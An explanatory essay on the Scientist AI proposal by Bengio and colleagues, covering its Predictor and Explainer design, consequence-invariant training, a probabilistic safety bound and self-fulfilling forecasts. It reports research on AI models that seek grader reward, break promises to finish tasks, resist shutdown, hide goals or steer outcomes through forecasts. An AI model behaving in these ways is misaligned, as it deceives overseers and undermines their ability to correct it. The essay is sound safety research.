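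The border between the two kinds of record is less clear than the definitions suggest. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.) Yet the 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists inferred both from many measurements, most of which reach the rest of us through papers, where a published number is strictly somebody's claim to have made a measurement.

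Treating these two examples as facts does no harm. But someone has to decide which claims count as settled science, and mistakes would be hard to undo because the system treats anything recorded as fact as certain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting may introduce rare errors and recommend checking data quality.

### A disputed claim, step by step

The A-Lab reported making 41 new compounds, but Leeman and colleagues judged that none of them were new. This dispute shows how an AI might propose theories and experiments without running any. Let X be the statement that a particular A-Lab sample contained a new compound.

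The developers would enter the X-ray measurement as a factual observation and the two papers as communication acts: the A-Lab team claimed in 2023 that X is true, and Leeman and colleagues claimed in 2024 that X is false. Both records are correct, although the claims contradict each other.

The component that proposes explanations is now called the *Explainer*. It has to propose X itself as a possible reason for the A-Lab's claim, and it might add that the laboratory's software tends to mistake known compounds for new ones. The *Predictor* then estimates how probable each of these statements is. (Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator.)

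As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probability of X starts at 50%. The software reports a new compound for 90% of the samples that contain one and 60% of those that don't. The A-Lab's claim is then 1.5 times as likely if X is true, which raises the probability of X to 60%. Suppose also that critics who re-examine such a claim reject it 10% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Their rejection is eight times as likely if X is false, so it lowers the probability of X from 60% to about 16%.

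Suppose that a hundred news sites had repeated the A-Lab's announcement. If the journalists simply copied it, they would have written the same articles whether or not the compound was new. The Explainer can propose copying as the cause, and X then stays at 16%. A model trained to imitate text would have a hundred more copies of the claim in its training data.

Both teams based their conclusions on the same X-ray pattern, which is in the data as a fact. A Predictor good enough at crystallography could interpret the pattern directly and give less weight to what either team wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect something like this in general. One fact about a compound can explain what many authors wrote about it in different languages, so a theory that includes the fact should explain their claims more simply than one that treats each claim separately.

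That seems right where many independent measurements exist. But a shared mistake can also be a simple explanation. If every laboratory in a field used the same faulty software, their reports would agree, and the Predictor could discover the mistake only from evidence produced without that software. Bengio and colleagues state as an assumption that factual explanations will dominate, and they recommend testing it in any real system.

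### One component proposes, the other judges

The Predictor can answer a question directly, which is fast but unreliable on unfamiliar questions. For a more careful answer, the Explainer generates several sets of statements that bear on the question. The Predictor evaluates whether the statements in each set are true and how probable the answer is given them, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good sketch of a proof can justify much more confidence than a first impression if each step holds up.

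The user can read the proposed statements along with the final number. A chemist who disagrees with the 16% could see that it depends on a low opinion of the laboratory's software and question that opinion.

In the 2025 design, the world model had to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. In the 2026 version, the Explainer only makes suggestions, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer can therefore be held to a lower safety standard, since it does not matter much if it sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them.

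However, the Predictor can only evaluate what it receives. If the Explainer never mentions that the software confuses certain compounds, the Predictor may still have learned this from its data, but nothing prompts it to use that information. Requiring X to be included guarantees one relevant statement, but the quality of the rest depends on the Explainer.

### Choosing an experiment

Suppose that the film theory (A) and the solvent theory (B) each have a probability of 50%. To compare experiments, we need a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is *entropy*:

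H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over the theories

where p is the probability of each theory. As before, two theories at 50% give 1 bit of uncertainty, and at 90% and 10% about 0.47 bits remain. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the result, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

A chemist could change the additive and see whether the cell lasts longer. Suppose a longer life, which counts as a positive result, has probability 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. The chemist could instead warm the cell, which gives a positive result with probability 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B.

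| Experiment | Positive if A is true | Positive if B is true | A after a positive result | A after a negative result | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the additive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Warm the cell | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% | 0.007 bits |

For the additive, a positive result has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it raises the probability of A to 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%. Either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

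The chemist would learn little from warming the cell. A positive result raises the probability of A to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.20 / 0.45, or about 44%. The average uncertainty afterwards is still 0.993 bits. The chemist would have to warm at least 73 cells to expect as much information as from changing the additive once.

An experiment is more informative the more the theories' predictions of its result differ. The result of warming the cell is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss, but that alone does not make the experiment informative.

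If there is a list of possible experiments, ordinary code can rank them by expected gain. For the 720 battery recipes, the code would ask the Predictor for the probability of a long-lived cell under each of the two theories, which takes 1,440 questions.

Most scientists have no such list. For them, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train another neural network, an experiment generator, that suggests an experiment more often the more information it would provide. It would learn entirely from imagined results. The system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the posterior and draws a result that this theory would produce. It then calculates

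log₂ [ P(result | theory) / P(result) ]

For the change of additive under theory A, this is 0.85 bits if the result is positive, which happens 90% of the time, and −2.32 bits if it is negative. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as before. Another network learns to estimate this average from a description of the experiment. Its estimates guide the generator, and no step involves a laboratory.

The generator undervalues experiments on factors that the theories leave out, though. If neither theory gives the metal casing of the cell any role, both predict that a new casing will make no difference, so the generator calculates zero expected gain from trying one. Yet the casing might be the real cause. A chemist with a hunch about it would run an experiment that the system ranks last, and would sometimes be right.

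Expected information gain also does not account for an experiment's cost, its danger or whether anyone cares about the answer. Testing a recipe that would explode under one theory and be harmless under the other would rank very high. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use Scientist AI itself to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals before anyone acts on them.

### What people do

After people run an experiment, they add the result to the system's data. A chemist who changed the additive would record the cell's lifetime as a factual observation and their opinion of why it lasted so long as a communication act.

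To keep the training consequence-invariant, Bengio and colleagues use later results only by adding them to the dataset for a new training run, and they leave the system in use unchanged. That could be slow, since a laboratory with new results every week can hardly retrain a large model every week.

The chemist could speed up research by describing the new result in the context of the next question, and Bayes' rule would treat it much like any other data, but this would weaken the separation. The 2025 paper describes feeding new observations and the system's own answers back into its queries as a way to convert it into an agent, which the system's designers want to avoid when they use it purely as a theorist.

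Fornasiere and colleagues describe a still more passive system, Scientist AI, which neither performs experiments nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories explain the observations equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both. It has no drive to look for a test that would decide between them, and the researchers say a user cannot give it that drive.

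This is hard to reconcile with an experiment generator, which is trained entirely to search for such tests. Bengio suggested a possible reconciliation in his 2025 talk: the system plans no experiments itself, but people can later use its understanding to plan them. On this reading, the Predictor only supplies the 0.9 and the 0.1, and a person, who is the one wanting to know which theory is right, asks for these numbers and works out the 0.53 bits. However, the safety argument in the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor, so a separately trained experiment generator would need its own safety argument.

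### What exists so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had used GFlowNets and related methods to generate causal theories and sample them approximately in proportion to their posterior probability. But each theory covered a single domain and was short enough for a neural network much smaller than the leading AI models to handle. No one had yet shown whether the methods would work at a larger scale.

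The July 2026 paper adds a mathematical framework and arguments for the Predictor's accuracy and safety. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. This is a serious gap, because somebody will have to sort an enormous amount of text into observations and claims and attach the right source to each claim. The accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, and the paper leaves measuring how far a real system would fall short to future work.

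They also depend on the Predictor understanding statements about the world as people intend them. When asked in the 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the latent variables could drift, so that "X is true" came to mean something else inside the network. He had arguments against this happening but couldn't rule it out. The 2026 paper suggests tests such as asking the same question in different words and languages, and checking whether the system distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X".

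Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pre-trained model, so developers cannot convert an existing language model if they want the full safety argument to apply. Retraining such a model on rewritten data would be a much cheaper experiment, and Bengio and colleagues say it could provide evidence about the approach.

LawZero does not seem to have published a test of the Explainer, the Predictor or the rewriting of sources. The only experiment on its own list of research is relevant to AI safety, but it studies existing language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed a sentence, either by switching off part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use similar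 disturbances in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to recognise that it is being trained.

Money does not appear to be the main obstacle. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided 300 million Canadian dollars (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale.

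Researchers could start with a smaller but still useful test. They could take scientific disputes that were later settled, rewrite the literature from before the settlement as claims and observations, and retrain an existing model on it. They could then compare its probabilities with those of a copy retrained on the original text. If the rewriting works as intended, the model trained on the rewritten text should do better on questions where most of the published claims were wrong.

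## Can a system trained only to explain data acquire goals?

Some of today's language models flatter their users and resist shutdown because training gave them these tendencies, even though nobody programmed them in. Scientist AI could likewise acquire goals that aren't in its code. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a suitable training method makes a dangerous Predictor very unlikely. The method removes the best-understood cause of unwanted goals, but the likelihood of the other causes depends on two quantities that nobody can yet calculate.

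### Selecting for consequences and selecting for fit

Training works by selection. A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developers' software repeatedly scores the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Suppose a model recommends battery recipes and is scored on the lifetime of the cells that chemists then make. Training tends to keep any adjustment that leads to longer lifetimes, whatever the reason it works. The model might learn to understand electrolytes better. But if chemists assemble cells more carefully when the model calls a recipe promising, the scoring also favours exaggeration, and the model might learn to exaggerate the promise of certain recipes even though the developers never asked for this.

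If the developers instead score the model on how well it explains a fixed table of past lifetimes, exaggeration only lowers the score. The model's predictions cannot change the numbers in the table, so influencing chemists does not raise its score.

Most training falls somewhere between these cases. When Bengio and colleagues presented their 2025 paper on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, one co-author described a spectrum. At one end is a system scored on a company's stock price while it acts many times a second for years. The co-author thought any competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for current language models is many steps down, because the tasks are shorter and less tightly connected to the outside world. At the other end, the score depends directly on the system's outputs and not on anything they cause.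 The co-author thought an agent was much less likely there, but could not rule out one arising by accident.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Scientist AI's designers want the Predictor at that far end. Their requirement covers the score, the rule for adjusting the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. For a battery laboratory, this would mean the following.

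| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Scoring the Predictor on how well it explains recorded cell lifetimes | Yes |
| Training it to predict what chemists would do after reading its answer | Yes |
| Keeping the version that is most accurate on the fixed data | Yes |
| Adding later results to the data for a new training run | Yes |
| Rewarding answers that users liked | No |
| Keeping the version whose forecasts proved best after release | No |
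| Penalising answers because they would probably cause harm | No |

The reason for the last ban is that a Predictor trained to avoid harm would prefer some futures to others, and it could act on that preference by slanting its answers. The designers therefore leave harm prevention to a *guardrail*, which has the Predictor estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and withholds the answer if the probability is too high. The criteria are written in ordinary code that people can inspect.

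The ban on choosing versions by their performance after release is easy to break without noticing. A team that keeps the most successful of 20 versions has not adjusted any weights in response to events, but it has favoured any version whose forecasts helped bring about what they predicted.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a kind of symmetry. If two futures are equally probable given the past, swapping them should make no difference to the training. In their example, a counter moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. If the forecast gives a step up any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A Predictor could therefore push the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. All of these forecasts would be correct,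 so requiring accuracy would not rule out this steering.

The symmetry does rule it out. Up and down are interchangeable here, so a Predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a step up at −5, it should forecast a 60% chance of a step down at +5. A Predictor that steers towards +10 breaks this rule because it pushes upwards from both places. The symmetry excludes many goals in this way, but not all. A Predictor that always pushes the counter back towards zero still follows the rule, because zero is its own mirror image.

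The symmetry requirement applies to the training process rather than to the Predictor itself, since a real Predictor will make some lopsided errors. Training that favours neither +10 nor −10 could still, by chance, produce a Predictor that heads for one of them. The July 2026 safety bound is meant to show that this is unlikely.

### The safety bound

The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, raises the odds of this event by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. For example, if the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the system answers nothing, and the limit is a doubling of the odds, a Predictor that raises the probability to 5 in 10,000 is dangerous. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers both a Predictor with a secret aim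 and one whose errors happen to combine to make the event more likely.

Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*. The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior, so the Predictors in one band are about equally inaccurate. The bound is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band when networks are randomly initialised, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. After training, the dangerous fraction of any band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

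Suppose, with invented numbers, that one Predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band. If training can make dangerous Predictors up to 100 times more likely, the probability of ending up with one is at most 1 in 10,000. If training can make them up to a million times more likely, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem requires only that this factor, C_bad, be finite, so whether the bound is useful depends on how large C_bad is.

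The case for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to get 100 harmful replies past the Predictor for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

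But errors within one network are seldom independent. A single mistaken belief about how people become depressed could make a Predictor misjudge all 10,000 replies in the same way. If one Predictor in a million in that band had this flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million, even if multiplying the separate error probabilities gave a far smaller number. Goals matter for the same reason, because one goal can coordinate any number of errors. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that harmful errors could be far less rare if they lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

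Starting with random networks doesn't help much either. R_shell includes bands with very low loss, and a random network in one of these bands is already an excellent predictor. One could measure the dangerous fraction of a band by repeatedly generating random weights until the loss is low enough, then checking whether the resulting network is dangerous. This amounts to an extremely slow method of training, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion said that people presumably do not consider it safer than ordinary training.

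The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training can respond to a network's errors and to how the loss changes with the weights, but it has no signal that marks a Predictor as dangerous. It could therefore favour dangerous Predictors over equally accurate safe ones only by accident. That is a good reason to expect less enrichment than under outcome training, though it doesn't give a number.

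### What is proved and what is assumed

The parts of the argument have very different standing.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has the required symmetry | Proved |
| The bound holds, given C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| R_shell is tiny for harms that need many coordinated errors | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence-invariance |
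| Even the exact posterior, with the guardrail, would be safe to use | Assumed, to be checked for each use |
| Nobody designed the prior or the data to steer events | Assumed |

The assumption about the exact posterior needs attention because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and a thousand answers that each slightly raise the odds of harm could together raise them a lot. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

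Bengio and colleagues also judge danger by the posterior, so their safety argument does not cover hazards for which the data contain no evidence. They also exclude human misuse, deliberately manipulative queries, agents built on top of the Predictor and groups of interacting Predictors. They exclude honest mistakes only if the mistakes are uncoordinated, so the argument covers the chatbot example with a single mistaken belief.

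Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a weaker result. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and it will be safe if the exact posterior is safe. This result doesn't depend on either quantity in the bound, but it describes a limit that no real system reaches.

Experiments could more easily refute than confirm the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. The paper proposes training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding several would count heavily against the claim. But if a team trained 1,000 and found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are dangerous. Showing that fewer than one in a million are dangerous would require training about three million Predictors and finding none with a perfect test for danger.

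### An optimiser inside the network

Training for accuracy might produce a network that contains a search process with its own aim, which researchers call an *inner optimiser*. Some kind of search would be useful to a Predictor, since looking for good moves helps it predict a strong chess player's next move, and looking for good explanations helps it explain a set of measurements. Such a search is harmless as long as it ranks moves by how good they are for the player and explanations by how well they fit the measurements. It becomes dangerous if it ranks the Predictor's own answers by the effects they would have.

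Training on fixed data does not reward a system for having goals, but it might not penalise the system for having them either. A network with its own goal could predict accurately throughout training in order to be released, and its answers on the training data would match those of an honest Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous inner optimiser has to show up in one of two ways. Its strategy could appear among the statements the Explainer proposes, where people can read it. Otherwise it has to consistently give wrong answers to questions about harm, which increases the loss. They require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that these errors affect the loss.

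The increase in loss could be very small. Suppose that 1% of the training weight is on questions about harm and the network gets one in 10,000 of them wrong. Its errors would affect a millionth of the total weight, which would be hard to notice in an already imperfect network. The researchers accept that localised errors can stay within a loss band, and again rely on rarity to address them. They also concede that a network could hold beliefs that are never expressed in words.

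The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out but not impossible. Every answer comes from the same weights, so a network with a fixed aim could pursue it in each answer separately, much as people with the same instructions can work toward the same end without meeting.

### Human drives in human text

Consequence-invariance alone would not keep out every goal. The first stage of training a language model also uses fixed data, which is text that people have already written. But people write to persuade, to protect themselves and to get what they want, and a model that continues their sentences has to produce what someone with those aims would write. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that models pick up human drives such as self-preservation in this way. If someone asks a model about being switched off, it may answer as a frightened character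 in a novel would. If a scaffold turns the model's text into actions, the model could also act as that character would.

The proposed remedy is to rewrite the sources as records of who said what. If a character begged for his life, the Predictor is then trained to explain why he did, and never to beg itself. An existing language model would bring along any drives it had already acquired, which is a strong reason to train the Predictor from scratch.

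The rewriting doesn't remove the knowledge, however. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would retain everything an ordinary language model needs to predict the next word. One could get that prediction by asking it how likely each possible word is to come next. So the frightened character is still represented somewhere in the network. The hope is that he only affects answers to questions about what people would say.

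A critic on LessWrong suggested that a model that has learned to predict deceptive agents might apply the pattern to itself. That is a guess about how networks generalise, and researchers could test it. They could train two Predictors on records that differ only in how badly the speakers wanted people to believe a claim, then ask each Predictor how likely the claim is to be true. The speakers' motives are evidence about their reliability, so the Predictor trained on the more self-interested speakers should give the claim a lower probability. If it gave a higher one, the speakers' goals would be biasing its answers.

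### Theories about itself

A system that explains everything in its data will eventually have to include itself in its explanations, if only because people will write about it and act on its answers. Scientist AI's designers intend this and require the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if it published a given answer, since otherwise it could not predict the consequences of its own use.

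The LessWrong critic thought this makes it hard to maintain that the system has no persistent goals. According to the critic, any mismatch between the system's picture of the world and reality could produce the equivalent of a goal, even without hidden aims or inaccurate predictions. For example, a battery model might always slightly overrate one solvent in cases that nobody can check. Over the years, laboratories would buy more of it, publish more about it and train more people to use it. The error would have the same steady effect as a preference for the solvent, even though the model had no such preference.

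This is a fair objection to any claim that safety follows from the absence of motives. It is a weaker objection to the 2026 bound, which covers coordinated errors whatever their cause. But it makes the bound harder to satisfy, because a single persistent bias is much simpler for a network to have than a plan.

The critic also pointed out that the data may fit several pictures of the world, each with its own consistent set of answers, and that a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. A system that computed the exact posterior would have no such choice, because the posterior fixes the weight of each theory. A real network only approximates these weights, and the worse the approximation, the more room it has to choose.

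### Agency by degrees

These objections reflect a broader one, that the line between agents and other systems is less sharp than the 2025 paper suggests. The critic's example was a program that rates chess moves by quality. If someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "ratings", it plays chess, although the program itself has not changed.

The co-author agreed that agency is a matter of degree and argued that the key factor is how training selected the outputs. Developers could train the chess program on a fixed collection of expert ratings, or let it play and reward it for winning. The two programs might recommend the same move in most positions, but only the second was selected for whatever makes opponents lose, which could include moves that work only because they confuse people.

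By the end of the exchange, the two were closer than they had seemed. The critic accepted that the proposed measures all push away from agency and called the direction promising. They still disagreed about how easily agents arise by accident, and the critic expected most of the protections to fail against a system with superhuman abilities. (Other participants argued about whether acting on a system's advice creates an agent, which is a separate question.)

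Another participant raised a problem that neither had addressed. Because agency is useful, training that discourages it may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, such as the ability to cure a disease. That extra computing power may make agency more likely. The participant thought experiments might be needed to find out whether the training reduces agency more than the extra computing power increases it. Comparisons of training methods should therefore hold ability constant rather than computing power.

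### Do hidden agendas cost too many bits?

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also found reason for optimism in the prior, which favours honest theories without hidden agendas. Longer theories start out less probable, so an agenda that takes ten bits to write down makes a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset.

Suppose an honest theory gives an electrolyte a 20% chance of overheating. A second theory agrees with it about all past data but has an agenda to get the electrolyte approved, so it puts the chance at zero. Because the two fit past data equally well, the penalty still makes the second theory's weight 1,024 times smaller than the first's. If these are the only theories, their weighted average is 19.98%, so the agenda barely changes the answer.

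The factor of 1,024 is the penalty for one particular agenda, and the penalty for having some agenda is lower because many are possible. Ten bits can encode 1,024 different messages. If each described a different agenda, the theories with agendas would together have the same prior weight as the honest one. The combined effect should be far smaller than this worst case, because most ten-bit strings would not describe a coherent agenda and different agendas would favor different outcomes.

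As a further protection, the 2026 design requires every causal mechanism that the system applies to the future to apply to the past too. This rules out a theory in which the electrolyte simply becomes safe next year. A theory could still include an agent who has been waiting all along, because the same mechanism would explain why the agent waits now and acts later. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior that gave such an agent high probability would also predict the harm it does, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

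A more basic weakness is that the penalty applies to theories, while the worry about inner optimisers concerns the network that evaluates them. A network's weights are not a theory in the posterior, and training does not halve a network's probability for every extra bit. Bengio and colleagues recognise this in the 2026 paper and treat a malicious process hidden in the weights as a departure from the posterior. The argument from length therefore supports the safety of the ideal that the Predictor is supposed to approach, but assessing the network that developers actually train requires going back to C_bad and R_shell.

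### Can feedback return through repeated rounds?

A laboratory would repeatedly retrain the system on data that the system's own suggestions had helped shape. This retraining doesn't reward the version that made the suggestions, because that version's training is over.

Between runs, however, the developers decide which version to build on, which settings to reuse and which project to fund, and they will naturally prefer versions that helped the chemists. Bengio and colleagues' design also excludes this, since the outcomes of using one Predictor may not influence the selection of the next. A software team can follow this rule when it compares saved versions, but a whole organisation would find it much harder, because people who know which version led to the new battery would have to ignore that when making these decisions.

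If developers train eight versions and keep the one that did best after release, a rare trait becomes at most eight times as likely in the version they keep. If they repeat this for seven rounds and later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, the combined factor could reach 8^7, or about two million. Even if only one Predictor in a million was dangerous to begin with, the upper bound on the chance of keeping a dangerous one would then exceed 100% and rule nothing out.

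This is a worst case because it requires every round to favour another part of the same dangerous trait, whereas developers who choose versions for useful answers will mostly get useful answers. Starting each version from new random weights would also remove most of what it inherits from the previous one, though the developers' choice of data and settings would carry over. But the calculation shows that a few decisions by people could undo a large margin of safety, even if no single training run breaks the rules.

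More subtly, one version of the system might tend to suggest experiments whose results are easy to predict. The next dataset would then be easier to explain, and the next version would score better. If developers took the better score as a sign of progress and kept the design that produced it, they would be selecting for designs that influence the data, without looking at what happened in the laboratory.

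### What experiments show about training and goals

The best evidence on how training produces goals comes from reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue high scores from the *grader*, the automatic process that evaluates their work. This is hard to observe directly because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that pursues what the developers want.

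The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader and the users disagreed. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

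They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run.

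In a test of honesty, a model had to break an explicit promise to complete a task. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completed tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards what the grader rewards from 33 to 86 points.

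These effects are large, but they don't show that o3 had a lasting goal. Højmark and colleagues measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. This measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The results also apply only to the situations tested. The researchers could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents affected the results.

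*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training-course project, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One small project can't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't produce measurable reward-seeking in every model.

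It is an open question why reward-seeking would appear in one model and not in another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare explanations quantitatively. One possible explanation is the diversity of the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, which uses a deliberately simple model, finds that thinking about reward is more likely to take over when the tasks are more diverse, because a model would otherwise need a separate trick for each task, while working out what the grader will reward helps on all of them. In the paper's simple model, reward-seeking can dominate after training however rare it is at the start, provided that the tasks are diverse enough.

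That is a warning about the safety bound, because it shows that a trait's rarity at the start offers little protection if training rewards the trait. Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove that reward. The o3 results suggest that banning feedback from after release would not be enough by itself. An automatic grader's rewards during training need not depend on anything that happens once the model is in use, so a narrow reading of the ban would permit this kind of training. Scientist AI's other requirements would have to exclude it, above all the requirement that only the exact posterior gets a perfect score. Code that merely looks right can fool a grader that checks code, so a model can score higher by learning what the grader checks. With a fixed set of data and a score that is perfect only for the exact posterior, knowing how the scorer works would help a model only by improving its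 predictions.

These experiments all concern reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about a model trained purely to predict. A direct test could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues, who expect it to work for other tendencies too. Researchers would train two copies of a predictor on documents about what will happen if it answers yes to a certain scientific question. One copy's documents would say that the developers then keep the system running, and the other's would say that they delete it. Both copies would have the same evidence about the question itself, so if the predictor has no goals, they should assign the same probability to yes. A consistent difference would suggest that it has a preference about whether it keeps running.

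## Does acting on its answers turn it into an agent?

Even if the Predictor has no goals of its own, people will act on its answers. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper, one participant thought that the system is already an agent if people intend to run the experiments it suggests or follow any of its advice. If that were right, handing the experiments to people would make much less difference than Scientist AI's designers hope.

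### Outputs chosen for their effects

Another participant replied that the worry about agents comes from how their outputs are selected. An agent's outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them, so if people respond differently, the outputs have to change too. An oracle's answers have to meet a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people will do with them. If people respond differently, the answers stay the same and the outcomes change.

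This suggests a test. Suppose solvent A is more stable than solvent B, and a chemist tells the model she will buy whichever one it rates lower. A model that aims to get A into batteries would have to rate B higher. An oracle would still rate A higher, and the chemist would buy B.

One participant replied that people seldom use answers in such contrary ways. They ask what code to put into a robot, and then they use that code. The participant thought that a random link between answers and actions would probably be fine. But could an oracle trained only for truth still push the world in some direction if people used its answers in the most obvious way?

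Acting on an oracle's answers can turn it into an agent if the question contains a goal. For example, "Which program would make this robot assemble the most cells per hour?" has a true answer, and the oracle has to compare the effects of many programs to find it. If a factory runs the chosen program without anyone reading it, the robot will behave much as it would under an agent trained to assemble cells, and may damage things that the question didn't mention.

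The defender of oracles is right that the oracle itself is not an agent. The goal comes from the question, and the same oracle would be just as good at finding the program that assembles the fewest cells. It also has no goal of its own that would lead it to slant its next answer to protect the first program. But the objector is right that the oracle, question and robot together can act as an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The only separation left is that people can read the goal in the question and can decline to run the program, and they give up the second when they paste in the code unread.

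The defender explicitly set aside one case, in which the truth of an answer depends on whether anyone hears it.

### When a forecast decides the outcome

Suppose a foundation asks a model how likely a drug trial is to succeed. If the forecast is at least 50%, the foundation funds the trial fully, and the trial then succeeds 70% of the time. If the forecast is lower, the foundation pays for a small trial, which succeeds 10% of the time.

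Either a 70% forecast or a 10% forecast would be correct if made. Each is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that comes true, or becomes likelier, because somebody made it. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes *performative*. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that even a system that only tries to be correct could in effect choose freely among such forecasts.

If accuracy breaks the tie, it does so badly. A common measure is squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. If the forecast is q and the true chance is p, the expected squared error is

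(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for a wrong forecast, which is zero for both 70% and 10%. The second part reflects how unpredictable the trial is, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the fully funded trial and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the small one. Developers who kept whichever version of a model had the lowest error after release would therefore favour the version that gets the trial underfunded, even though the trial would then fail nine times out of ten.

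Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes this, and McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption and found that the best-scoring report generally isn't what the forecaster believes.

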